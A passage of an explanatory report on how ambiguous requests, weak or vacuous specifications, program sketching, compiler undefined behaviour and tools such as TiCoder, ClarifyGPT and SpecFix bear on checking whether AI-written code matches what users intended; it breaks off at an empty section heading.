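# Specification elicitation and the oversight of AI-written code

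## What does a specification say, and what does it leave open?

A specification is any statement of what a program must do. It can be a sentence in English, a set of tests or a formula in logic, and it usually permits more programs than its author had in mind. This is an old problem, but it matters more now that people ask AI systems for whole programs in a sentence or two, because the systems have to fill in whatever the request left out.

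The request "remove duplicates from a list" can be read in two ways. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which returns `[1,2,3,4]`, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which returns `[1,3,4]`. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, where the programmer wanted `[1,3,4]`. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a large language model typically answers with the single line `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. The code runs and looks right, and a user who wanted the 2 gone gets no hint that the request could be read another way.

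A coding agent given an ambiguous request may ignore the ambiguity and write code based on the most likely assumption. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents ask for clarification, calls this "silent failure" and found it to be the most common way of failing in single-turn settings. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models for code in Ansible, a language for configuring remote machines, to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They wanted a second copy on the remote machine, but all six models copied the file from the controlling machine to the remote one, perhaps because Ansible's copy command does that by default. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, report a similar case, in which a model asked for the maximum of a mixed list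 kept returning the largest number when the task's author wanted the largest integer.

Loose wording does no harm if every reading leads to the same behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, therefore call a request ambiguous only when two plausible readings give different outputs on at least one input. In one of their examples, a user asks for the product of a number's digits. For 3526 the answer is 180 if every digit counts, but 15 if the user meant only the odd digits and left out the word "odd". Nothing in the request suggests odd digits, so even a careful reader could not infer the requirement from it.

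Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He thinks the gap is as old as software and that AI makes it worse, partly because models write code faster than people can review it and partly because mistakes are hard to spot in fluent code. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI code generation, likens the way a model guesses what a programmer wants to the way programmers used to guess what a library did from its short README.

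### The forms a specification can take

A person has to read both an English request and a program to judge whether the program fails the request. If the request is to remove duplicates, anyone can see that a program that doubles every number is wrong. But no tool can use the English alone to choose between `[1,2,3,4]` and `[1,3,4]` as the correct output, because the request has no formal meaning to test against.

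The test "on `[1,2,3,2,4]`, return `[1,3,4]`" excludes the line of code that Lahiri quotes, and a computer can check it by running the program once. But it covers only one input, so a program that returned `[1,3,4]` for every list would pass. In property-based testing, the programmer states a general property and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. The property still has to exclude wrong programs. The model property for a sorting function in *The Specification Spectrum* is that no element of the result is larger than the next, which is also true of a function that always returns the empty list.

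Runtime assertions are conditions inside the program that the computer checks every time the program runs. They cover every input that occurs in use, but they slow the program somewhat and detect a violation only after it has happened. Endres and colleagues show two assertions that GPT-4 wrote for the duplicates request. `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))` requires the output to have as many distinct values as the input, which fits keeping one copy of each number. `all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)` requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, which fits removing every copy of a repeated number. A user who can read Python can compare the two and choose the one that matches what they meant.

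Neither condition fully determines the output, though. The condition on distinct values accepts the input `[1,2,3,2,4]` returned unchanged, and the condition on counts accepts an empty list. Lahiri fixes the second problem by also requiring every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result. The fixed version still accepts `[4,3,1]` and `[1,1,3,4]`, because it constrains neither the order of the result nor how often a number appears in it.

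Logical contracts use the same kind of condition in a richer language, with phrases such as "for every index i". In systems such as Dafny and Verus, a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) checks the code against the contract before anyone runs it, and a successful proof covers every valid input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in the proof language Lean, for deleting the element at position k of an array (positions start at 0). The contract has three conditions: the result is one element shorter, the elements before k stay as they were, and the later ones move one place to the left. For `[1,2,3,4,5]` and k = 2, the only result that meets all three is `[1,2,4,5]`. Without the condition on length, `[1,2,4]` would also meet the contract. Without the condition on earlier elements, `[2,2,4,5]` would, and without the condition on later ones, `[1,2,4,4]` would.

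Computers often cannot evaluate logical contracts on concrete examples, so the people who write them cannot easily try them out. For this reason, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) extended Verus in *Verus-SpecGym* to turn contracts into runnable checks. *AuXSpec* (2026) has models write each output condition twice, once as a logical statement for proofs and once as an executable one that Lean can run on test cases.

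Domain-specific languages, at the far end of Lahiri's range, are notations for one kind of task, complete enough that a tool can generate the program from the specification. In his example, 3DGen, AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a notation for data formats, and a verified compiler turns the result into C or Rust code. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. If the compiler is correct, the code matches the specification, but any misreading of the standard would carry over into the parser. Councilman and colleagues also use a narrow notation, but theirs reads almost like English because they want users to check it. A model would translate the user's request into the notation, and the user would read the result and accept or reject it. In their examples, an instruction to copy files labels each path "remote" or "controller", so a user can see the choice that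 all six models got wrong. Unlike in 3DGen, a model writes the program, and a verifier checks it against the specification.

*The Specification Spectrum* argues against always using the most exact form, because the full formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. That seems right, and Lahiri more or less concedes it. He proposes focusing effort where a misreading is likely, starting with a few tests and writing full contracts only where the stakes justify them.

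### Counting the outputs a specification admits

Assertions and logical contracts share a structure that makes "leaves open" precise. A precondition P picks out the valid inputs: P(x) is true when the program must handle x. A postcondition Q relates inputs to outputs: Q(x, y) is true when y is an acceptable result for x. The admitted outputs for an input x are then

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)},

the set of all results that the specification would accept. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify specifications by the size of this set. They assume deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input.

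| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Some input is valid, and A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x | For any integer x, the result equals x + 1 |
| Weak | A(x) has more than one member for some valid x | For any integer x, the result is greater than x |
| Vacuous | No input is valid | The precondition requires x to be above 5 and below 3 |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some valid x | For any integer x from 0 up, the result is an integer whose square is x (nothing works for 2) |

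The terms can overlap. The square-root example is weak as well as infeasible, since 4 has the roots 2 and −2.

Vacuous and infeasible specifications are both broken, but vacuous ones are more dangerous. No program that always finishes can meet an infeasible specification, so the proof fails and somebody notices. With a vacuous specification, there is no valid input on which a program could go wrong, so every program meets it and the verifier reports success.

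Some specifications are weaker than others. The weakest is the postcondition "true", which, as Endres and colleagues note, any program satisfies. Lahiri's pair of assertions for the duplicates request is also weak, but it leaves much less open and excludes `[1,2,3,4]`.

### Meeting the specification and matching the intent

These definitions describe only P and Q, and a verifier works with P, Q and the code. A proof that the code meets the specification therefore doesn't show that the specification matches what the user intended. In engineering, verification means checking the code against the specification, and validation means checking the specification against the user's intent.

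Agarwal and colleagues treat intent as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct answer for x, where one input can have several correct answers. A faithful specification accepts exactly those pairs. Their example is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, which returns −1 if the number is absent. In `[10,20,20,20,30]`, the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that requires only that the returned position hold a 20 is too permissive, because it would also accept position 3. One that always requires a valid array position is too strict, because it would reject −1 in a search for 24.

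Much of the literature describes specifications as "sound" and "complete", but papers define these words in opposite ways. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the wrong programs. Agarwal and colleagues and Ye and colleagues call a postcondition sound if it accepts only correct outputs and complete if it accepts every correct output. These two groups also disagree with each other about preconditions. This report instead uses "too permissive" and "too strict", both judged against the user's intent.

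Preconditions confuse people because a stricter precondition makes the specification more permissive. In the array example from Ye and colleagues, the right precondition is that k is smaller than the size of the array. If a model writes "smaller than the size minus one" instead, the specification is too permissive, because it no longer covers the last position and a program that crashes there still meets it. If the precondition allows values of k past the end of the array, the specification is too strict, because the program must then satisfy the postcondition for a deletion that makes no sense.

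Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can say whether a specification matches the intent, and that no cleverer design would change this. They treat the intent as a set of acceptable programs. No one can test directly whether a given program belongs to the set, because the only record of the set outside the user's head is the English description, which has no formal meaning. Having a model translate the request into a logical contract and verifying the code against it doesn't solve the problem, because the model has to make the same open choice with the same information. If the contract and the code both keep one copy of each number, the proof succeeds, but the program is still wrong for a user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, leaving `[1,3,4]`.

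Intent does leave evidence. When someone asks for a change to an existing program, the old code and its tests are evidence of what they want, and Lahiri counts them as part of the intent. Benchmarks depend on similar evidence. Endres and colleagues treat a reference solution as the truth, and Agarwal and colleagues use test cases from the competition site Codeforces. These stand-ins work because someone had already decided what the program should do and recorded it. For a new request, such evidence can improve a guess about what the user wants, but it remains a guess until the user confirms it.

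Users have authority over the specification but may lack the skill to check it. For example, the Python library numpy is packaged as python3-numpy on Debian, a version of Linux, and a user who has never heard of that package cannot tell whether a specification naming it is right. Councilman and colleagues keep such details out of what the user reads. The user sees "numpy" in their notation, and a knowledge base supplies the package name. A system called TiCoder instead shows the user sample inputs and outputs and asks for a yes or a no.

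A weak contract can still be the right one. Suppose a user wants a list of people in order of age, and two of them are 40. A contract that requires ascending ages and the same people as before is weak because it allows either order for that pair. If the user does not care which comes first, the contract is exactly right, and one that fixed the order would reject good programs. The contract is underspecified only if the choice matters, say because people of equal age should stay in alphabetical order. The same applies to an example from Councilman and colleagues, in which the task is to download a code repository with the tool git. Some generated programs install git first, and others assume it is already installed. A user whose machine already has git will probably accept either, unless they cannot give the program the administrator rights that an installation needs.

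A strong specification can also be wrong. For the duplicates request, a contract that allows only `[1,2,3,4]` leaves nothing open, but it is wrong for the programmer in HumanEval. Silva and colleagues, whose tool produces checkable certificates that a specification is weak or strong, found a real example among 218 methods from the Dafny-Synthesis benchmark. Human annotators had compared each specification with the English description of its task and marked this one as weak, but the certificate proved that it allows exactly one output for every valid input. Silva and colleagues compared the specification with the task and found that this output was not what the description asked for.

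## What happens when a machine fills in a partly written program?

In program sketching, a programmer writes the structure of a program and leaves holes for the details. A solver, which is a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, fills the holes. The programmer also supplies a specification, either as assertions or as a simpler, slower program that does the same job. The solver accepts any way of filling the holes that meets the specification.

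*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a language called Sketch, in which `??` marks a hole to be filled with a whole number. In one example, the program must find the lowest 0 in a string of bits, so that 01010011 gives 00000100. A programmer may remember that a fast trick for this uses addition, negation and a bitwise "and", but not the details. The programmer writes `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, adds a simple but slow loop that finds the same bit, and requires the two to agree. The solver fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second.

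### Guess, counterexample, new guess

The smallest sketch in the paper has one hole. The program computes `y = x * ??`, and an assertion requires that `y == x + x`. The solver needs a single constant c that works for every input:

∃c ∀x: x·c = x + x

Real sketches can have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible fillings, too many to try one by one. Solar-Lezama's method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, instead alternates between a guesser, which proposes a filling based on only a short list of inputs, and a checker, which searches for an input that makes that filling fail.

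The list starts with one random input, say 0. Every constant c works there, because 0·c = 0 + 0, so the guesser might propose 5. The checker then searches for an input on which 5 fails and finds, say, x = 3, where the program gives 15 and the assertion requires 6. That input joins the list, so the next guess has to satisfy 3c = 6, which leaves only c = 2. The checker finds no input on which 2 fails, and the loop ends.

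The method relies on a few awkward inputs to rule out every wrong filling. For code that removes an item from a linked list, these are the first item, the last item and a list with only one item, plus an ordinary case from the middle. In a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the solver found more than 1,024 constants after only 600 candidates. A few inputs are not enough when each one carries information about only one hole. One of Solar-Lezama's test programs adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in an empty table, and the loop needed as many rounds as there are inputs. The checker covers inputs only up to a bound that the user sets, so a filling can pass and still be wrong on a larger input.

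Sometimes several fillings satisfy the assertions. Another sketch has the form `??*x + ??*y + ??`, and its two assertions require the result to be at least 2x + y and at most 2x + y + 2. Solar-Lezama's solver returns 2x + y, but the algorithm may pick any candidate that fits, and 2x + y + 1 and 2x + y + 2 also fit. Suppose the function computes a delivery charge of 2 per parcel and 1 per stop, and its author wrote the assertions loosely to leave room for rounding. Then 2x + y + 2 would charge a customer 2 for no parcels and no stops. The solver would still be working correctly, because the author's assertions allow that charge.

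Sometimes it does not matter which filling the solver picks. To swap two numbers, x and y, without a spare variable, a program can combine them three times with the operation "exclusive or", storing each result in one of the two variables. The holes leave open which variable stores each result. The solver chooses y, x, y, but x, y, x works equally well. A user could not tell the two programs apart by their outputs, whereas the three delivery charges differ on every order.

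A programmer who prefers one filling can build that preference into the search. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* describes a 2012 variant of the loop that keeps searching after its first success. It records the value of a chosen hole, requires the next value to be smaller, and searches again until no smaller value works. If the chosen hole were the last one in the delivery sketch, and only values from 0 up were allowed, this would lead to 2x + y. But the programmer has to know that the smallest charge is the right one, and a programmer who knew that could have written a tighter assertion.

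### Permitted fillings, and who chooses among them

A program refines a specification if the specification permits everything the program does. If A(x) is the set of outputs permitted for input x, a deterministic program f refines the specification when f(x) is in A(x) for every valid x. A half-finished design may allow several outputs for the same input, and it refines the specification when all of them are in A(x) for every valid x. Programmers can therefore refine a design in steps, each of which settles some open choices and adds no new behaviour. All three delivery charges refine the pair of assertions.

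Computer scientists call an open choice angelic if it is made to help the program succeed, and demonic if it is made to hurt the program most. Solar-Lezama describes a sketch as a game between an angel and a demon. The angel must first commit to one constant for the hole, trying to keep the program from failing. The demon then picks the input, trying to make it fail.

The angelic operator in *Programming with angelic nondeterminism* (Bodik and colleagues, 2010) has more freedom. It stands in for code that the programmer has not written yet and, during a run, supplies a value that makes the program meet its specification, if such a value exists. Suppose the line `y = x * ??` now comes with the assertion that y equals x². The sketch has no solution, because no constant works for every x. The angelic operator succeeds by supplying 3 when x is 3 and 4 when x is 4, and a programmer who looks at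 those values can see that the missing code is `x`. If no value works, the code around the hole must already be wrong.

Angelic choice is useful for finding a program, but it is the wrong way to test a specification. If a helpful filler produces a good result, the specification permits at least one good result. The author needs to know that every permitted result is acceptable, because someone else will do the choosing:

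- Angelic: for each valid x, some y in A(x) is acceptable.
- Demonic: for each valid x, every y in A(x) is acceptable.

The delivery assertions pass the angelic test but fail the demonic one. A specification that fails the demonic test is too permissive, and a single bad program that meets the specification is enough to show this. That is why people test formal specifications with mutants. A weak specification can still pass the demonic test. For example, the contract for sorting people by age passes when the user doesn't mind how ties are ordered.

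### A permitted filling that leaks a secret

Even the demonic test, applied one output at a time, misses some bad fillings. Suppose a program can read a secret bit h and must set a public bit v. The specification is "set v to 0 or 1". Four deterministic programs meet it:

| Program | v when h = 0 | v when h = 1 | Does v reveal h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set v to 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Set v to 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
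| Set v to h | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Set v to 1 − h | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Copying the secret into v is a valid refinement, since the result is always 0 or 1, but anyone who sees v and knows the program then knows h. This is the refinement paradox, which Jeremy Jacob, John McLean and Carroll Morgan worked on. Similarly, in ordinary software, a request for "a unique label for each customer" permits a program that uses the customer's tax number.

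No postcondition can forbid the leak and still allow every harmless program. A postcondition applies to one run at a time, so it has to accept or reject each pair of values for h and v separately. To allow the program that always sets v to 0, it must accept the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0). To allow the one that always sets v to 1, it must accept (0, 1) and (1, 1). A postcondition that allows both programs therefore accepts all four pairs, so it also allows the program that copies the secret. The author could forbid the leak by requiring v to be 0, but that would also exclude the harmless program that always sets v to 1.

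A program does not leak a secret if any two runs that differ only in that secret produce the same public output. Security researchers call this property noninterference. Kammüller (2024) notes in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* that refinement does not preserve it in general.

In *The Shadow Knows* (2006), Morgan instead proposed changing the definition of refinement so that an implementation may reveal no more than its specification does. Under "set v to 0 or 1", an observer who sees v = 1 cannot rule out either value of h, but if the program copies h into v, the observer can rule out h = 0. Morgan's stricter refinement forbids this step because it reduces the observer's ignorance of h, but still allows a program that always sets v to 0. Kammüller extends the idea from sequential programs to infrastructures with many actors and policies.

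McIver and Morgan deny that this is a real paradox. They say it only shows that refinement is relative to the properties one chooses to track, and they point out that ordinary refinement does not preserve speed either. That is fair, but secrecy is harder to add to a specification than speed. An author who cares about speed can add a time limit, and a tester can check it on each run. A secrecy requirement must describe pairs or sets of runs, so an author who writes only preconditions and postconditions cannot state it.

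### Undefined behaviour in C

C compilers have been demonic fillers for decades. The C standard declares certain operations undefined, including reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing), dividing by zero, and adding two signed integers whose sum does not fit. If a program does any of these things, the standard permits any behaviour. To make programs faster, compilers assume that undefined operations never happen and delete code that could matter only if they did.

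Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) give an example from the Linux kernel in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*. The code reads a field through a pointer called `tun` before checking whether `tun` is null. Putting these two lines in the wrong order would normally be a mild bug. But reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, so the compiler gcc assumes from the first line that `tun` is not null and removes the check as redundant. This turned the bug into a vulnerability that an attacker could use to gain higher privileges.

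Refinement allows the compiler to do this. Wang and colleagues define a rewrite as legal if, for every input, either the old and new programs give the same result without any undefined operation, or the old program performs an undefined operation, in which case the new program may do anything. The standard in effect imposes a precondition on each operation, and many programmers don't know the precondition exists. A University of Washington lecture on the work describes the result as neither a compiler bug nor a specification bug, because the optimisation is legal and the specification does allow anything to happen.

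The researchers built a tool called Stack, which imitates an aggressive compiler, to find such code. Stack simplifies a program twice, first without assuming that undefined operations never happen and then with that assumption. Code that disappears only the second time is "unstable", meaning that whether a compiler keeps it depends on what the standard leaves undefined. In the kernel example, the program reaches the error branch only if `tun` is null, but the earlier read is legal only if `tun` is not null. A solver confirms that no value meets both conditions, so Stack reports the null check as unstable.

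They also tried six typical safety checks on 12 C and C++ compilers, and every compiler discarded at least one. Of the four versions of gcc they tested, the oldest, from 2001, discarded one check, and the newest, from 2013, discarded five. A newer compiler could therefore remove a safety check from a program whose source code had not changed.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, the team ran Stack on widely used systems software and reported the results to developers, who confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. In a separate survey of the Debian archive, Stack flagged unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++, about 40 per cent. These warnings were not confirmed as bugs, and some concern checks that were redundant. But the false-alarm rate seems low. The team examined all 68 reports for the database Postgres and judged only four to be harmless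 redundancy. Stack also misses some unstable code, and caught seven of ten known examples from real systems.

A bug in Postgres shows how hard it is to find an open choice by testing. A 64-bit signed integer runs from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives a number one too large to fit. The Postgres developers had a check for this, but they placed it after the division. They had tried the case in 2006 and thought it seemed fine. Wang and colleagues think they tested it on a 32-bit processor, where a library function returned −2⁶³ without raising an error. On 64-bit Intel-type processors, the division instruction stops the program, so anyone able to submit a query could crash the database server. The developers rejected the researchers' patch and wrote their own check. Stack flagged that check as well, although no compiler in the study removed it at the time.

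### When a language model fills the hole

Renaming every variable in a sketch to nonsense and deleting all the comments would not change the conditions a solver has to satisfy. A language model, by contrast, relies on names, comments and how other programmers usually finish similar code.

*Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-4, now an old model. The experiment used Hazel, a small research language built around typed holes. A typed hole is a gap in a program where the programming tools know what type of value the surrounding code needs. In one task, the hole was the main function of a program for painting with emoji. GPT-4 saw a one-line comment and a type requiring a function that takes a `Model` and an `Action` and returns a new `Model`. Without the definitions of those two types, it invented plausible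 ones, with actions such as "paint", "clear" and "undo". The program actually had "stamp emoji", "clear cell" and "fill row", and no "undo".

Blinn and colleagues measured how much the missing information mattered on five small applications written in Hazel, each with 10 to 15 tests of what a user would reasonably expect. With only the comment and the type names, the completions passed none of the tests. Adding the type definitions raised the average pass rate to 12 per cent, and adding the names and types of relevant helper functions as well raised it to 48. Up to two rounds of error messages from Hazel's own checker brought it to 76. In TypeScript, a mainstream language, the figures for the same four settings were 0, 53, 73 and 80 per cent. In Hazel, helper functions without the type definitions left the score at zero. The paper gives a total of 320 trials for the Hazel experiment, but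 eight settings, five applications and 20 trials of each would make 800, so the sample size is unclear. The scores are also weak evidence about current models, since the GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and had seen very little Hazel. They do show that a model without the relevant definitions falls back on what such programs usually contain.

A type is also a very loose specification. In one completion, GPT-4's code for clearing a cell of the painting put a heart in it. The program stores each emoji as text, so a heart has the right type, just as empty text does. A function that ignored the user's action and returned the painting unchanged would also have the right type.

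A model's habit of choosing the usual filling mostly helps someone who wants working code. Asked for a delivery charge of 2 per parcel and 1 per stop, a model is unlikely to add 2 for nothing, even if the assertions allow it. But the same habit makes a model a poor test of a specification. It fills a hole with the conventional answer, whereas an angel would search until it found something that meets the specification, and a demon would look for the worst thing permitted. A good result may only mean that the author's intent was conventional. When the intent is less usual, the author still gets the conventional program, as with the Ansible request that six models all interpreted in the same unwanted way.

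One remedy is to let the model guess and leave the final decision to a solver. *Guess & Sketch* (2023) does this to translate programs from one language to another. The model drafts the translation, and a solver fills the holes in the draft so that the new program gives the same result as the original on every input. If the original is deterministic, this specification fixes every output and leaves nothing for convention to settle. The method depends on having an original program, which does not exist when someone asks for something new.

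Researchers have since applied holes to coding agents. *LACUNA* (2026) treats each request to an agent as a typed hole in a running program. The surrounding code determines the type of the result, the model writes code to produce it, and a compiler checks that code against the type. If the check fails, the agent gets the error messages and can try again. The check catches type errors, such as code that returns text where the program needs a number, but it doesn't detect a wrong number.

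*Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes a construct for holes, now part of the programming language Bosque, that both people and agents can use. *A-JIT* (2026) builds on this construct. The developer attaches a comment and a statement of the expected behaviour to a hole, and an agent uses them to write the missing code. An agent or a user can also supply a result for the current input while the program runs, for instance −1 when the input is −5. Unlike an English request, such holes show a reader where the program is unfinished. But they mark only the choices that the developer knew were open. Whoever wrote the duplicates request would not have thought to leave a hole for what happens to the first 2.

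*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) adds people to the loop of guesses and counterexamples. In Solar-Lezama's version, a counterexample is an input on which the program breaks the written specification. Here it can start with an expert correcting a result. Each accepted case records the rule a repair must follow and a known bad repair that the checks must reject from then on. The specification grows to cover choices nobody had written down, but only after someone has noticed a bad result.

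If a solver fills in the program, the author can require the next filling to behave differently from the last on some input. The solver will then either find such a filling or show that none exists within its bounds. Asking a language model for another version offers no such guarantee, because every new completion may make the same choice as the first, a problem called semantic collapse.

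## Do several AI-written versions of a program show what the request left open?

A language model can write ten versions of a short program for a few cents. If two versions give different outputs on the same input, the request probably left something open, and the user can say which output they meant. Comparing versions can uncover choices that nobody thought to ask about, but only if the versions differ, and often they don't. On sets of deliberately flawed programming tasks, models wrote ten programs per task, and for roughly a quarter to a half of the tasks, all ten behaved alike and were wrong.

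The method has six steps:

1. Give the model the same request k times and collect k programs.
2. Run every program on the same inputs.
3. Group the programs that give the same output on every input.
4. Find a distinguishing input, on which two groups give different outputs.
5. Show the user that input with one of the outputs, and ask whether the output is right.
6. Discard the programs that conflict with the answer, and go back to step 4 if more than one group is left.

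Suppose a model writes ten programs in response to a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Six keep one copy of each number, three remove every number that occurs more than once, and one keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result.

| Input | Keep one copy (6 programs) | Remove repeated numbers (3 programs) | Keep one copy and sort (1 program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3]` | `[1,2,3]` | `[1,2,3]` | `[1,2,3]` |
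| `[3,1,2]` | `[3,1,2]` | `[3,1,2]` | `[1,2,3]` |
| `[1,2,3,2,4]` | `[1,2,3,4]` | `[1,3,4]` | `[1,2,3,4]` |

If the user rejects the output `[1,2,3,4]` for the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`, that answer eliminates seven programs at once. The inputs matter as much as the programs, because without a list with a repeated number, the six programs and the three would be in the same group and the user would never learn about the choice.

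### Finding an input that separates two programs

Distinguishing inputs are older than language models. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) built short, loop-free programs from a fixed set of operations. Instead of a written specification, their method needs an "oracle" that can give the right output for any input. The oracle could be a person, or an existing program whose code is too tangled to read, such as disguised malware.

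Seshia, one of the paper's authors, uses the example of a program that switches off the rightmost run of 1s in a string of bits, so that 10110 becomes 10000. A solver looks for a program that fits this one example. It might find one that keeps only the leading 1, which also turns 10110 into 10000. The solver then looks for another program that also fits, and for an input on which the two programs differ. For 11010, keeping the leading 1 gives 10000, while switching off the rightmost run gives 11000. The oracle returns 11000, which becomes a second example, and the search starts again.

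The search stops when the solver can't find another program that fits the examples but behaves differently. By then the user has answered a handful of questions and knows that no choices remain open, at least among programs built from the given operations.

Nobody can get that assurance for ordinary Python code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, think it inconceivable that a solver could produce inputs that distinguish programs in general-purpose languages like Python. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write both the candidate programs and a set of tests, then runs every program on every test. If no test separates the remaining programs, the model may just have missed a test that would.

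### TiCoder, with real users and with ideal ones

In an example from Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, a user asks for "the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder asks whether `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` should give `[2,3]`, and the user says yes. It then asks whether `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`, and the user says no. TiCoder discards the programs that keep the repeated 2.

The user has now made a choice that the request didn't mention, without reading any code. But "no" rules out only one output. A program that ignores every value occurring twice in a list would return an empty list for that question, so neither answer would rule it out. In another version of TiCoder, a user who rejects an output can also type the right one, and typing `[2]` would rule out that program too.

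To keep the number of questions down, TiCoder asks first about the test that splits the programs most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f),

with a score of 0 if no program either passes or fails. In the duplicates example, the test "`[1,2,3,2,4]` gives `[1,3,4]`" passes on three programs and fails on seven, so it scores 3/7. The test "`[3,1,2]` gives `[3,1,2]`" scores only 1/9, since it would usually remove just the one program that sorts. A test on which all ten programs agree scores 0 and goes to the back of the queue.

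Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers. (Nine came from academia, though Lahiri calls the group professional developers.) Each participant did three tasks, such as finding a function that returns the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Each task had five candidate programs, four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written and one correct one. The participant had to pick the correct program or say that there wasn't one. In one task, they saw all five programs and got no help. In another, TiCoder showed them two tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed programs according to their answers. In the remaining task, they saw the inputs of two tests and had to supply the outputs.

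Participants judged correctly 40 per cent of the time without help and 84 per cent of the time with the yes-or-no questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). With the questions, their reported mental workload also fell from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale, and they took no longer. When they had to supply the outputs, they were right 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than having no help.

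One test shows why supplying outputs was harder. It asked for the smallest number missing from `[1,2,4,6]`, which is 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer wrote 3. Recognising a correct output seems easier than producing one, although Fakhoury and colleagues admit that some people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had shown it to them. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

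The study is small, with 15 judgements for each of the three conditions. The setup was also favourable, because the researchers selected tests that each caught one or two of the five programs and included a correct program in the list. The result therefore shows that people can make good use of a distinguishing input once they have one, but not how often a model would supply one.

The researchers also ran a larger test with simulated users, using seven models and two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises for beginners). Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per task, and the benchmark's solution supplied the simulated user's answers, so they were never wrong. The researchers measured pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program the user would get is correct. They report that pass@1 rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five questions,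 but the gains in their results table average about 33.5 points. The two GPT-4 models, the strongest in the test, gained 16 to 22 points.

Those figures are for the version in which the simulated user corrects wrong outputs. It beat the yes-or-no version in the simulation but did worse with real people, who, unlike the simulated user, make arithmetic mistakes. The yes-or-no gains are probably the better guide to real use. On HumanEval, that version raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 62.6 per cent to 78.4 per cent after one question and 81.3 per cent after five.

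Even a user who answers every question correctly can only choose among the programs the model wrote. On HumanEval, GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 programs per task, and at least one was correct for 89.6 per cent of the tasks. For the other 10.4 per cent, no answers from the user could have led to a correct program.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

Most requests are clear enough, and a tool that asked questions about all of them would be annoying. To decide when to ask, *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) samples several programs and runs them on generated inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns a program without asking anything. Otherwise, a language model compares the programs that behave differently and writes a question about the difference, such as whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order. With ten human participants answering the questions, GPT-4's pass@1 on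 a cleaned-up version of MBPP rose from 71.0 to 80.8 per cent.

ClarifyGPT takes different behaviour among the programs as a sign that the request is unclear, which is reasonable, though the programs may also differ because one of them has a bug. It also assumes that the request is clear if the programs behave identically. This is a much bigger assumption, and the system relies on it whenever it asks no clarifying question.

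Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, use the same signal without a user. Their tool, SpecFix, rewrites the request until the model's programs agree. It measures disagreement by semantic entropy. If a share pᵢ of the programs falls into group i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of the programs' behaviour is 0 when they all behave alike. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they split evenly between two behaviours. One request reads "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", without making clear whether vowels should also change case. Ten per cent of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of every letter and the other 90 per cent swapped the case of consonants only, which gives an entropy of about 0.47. An example in the request showed that the 10 per cent were right, so a system that took the majority's answer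 would have returned the wrong program.

Another of their requests, to delete the "repeating" connections in a network, can be read in the same two ways as the request to remove duplicates. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept one copy of each connection. As before, an example in the request showed that this was wrong. The entropy was 0, so a check for disagreement would not have flagged the request as ambiguous.

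SpecFix did catch the problem, because it also checks whether the programs reproduce the examples in the request, and none of the 20 did. It reworded the request to say "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", after which the model got it right every time. Across HumanEval and MBPP, these rewrites raised pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points. But the correction to the connections request depended on an example that a person had written. When there are no examples, SpecFix rewords the request to make the model's most likely reading even more likely. That makes the programs agree, but it could just as easily reinforce a misreading.

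### When every version makes the same choice

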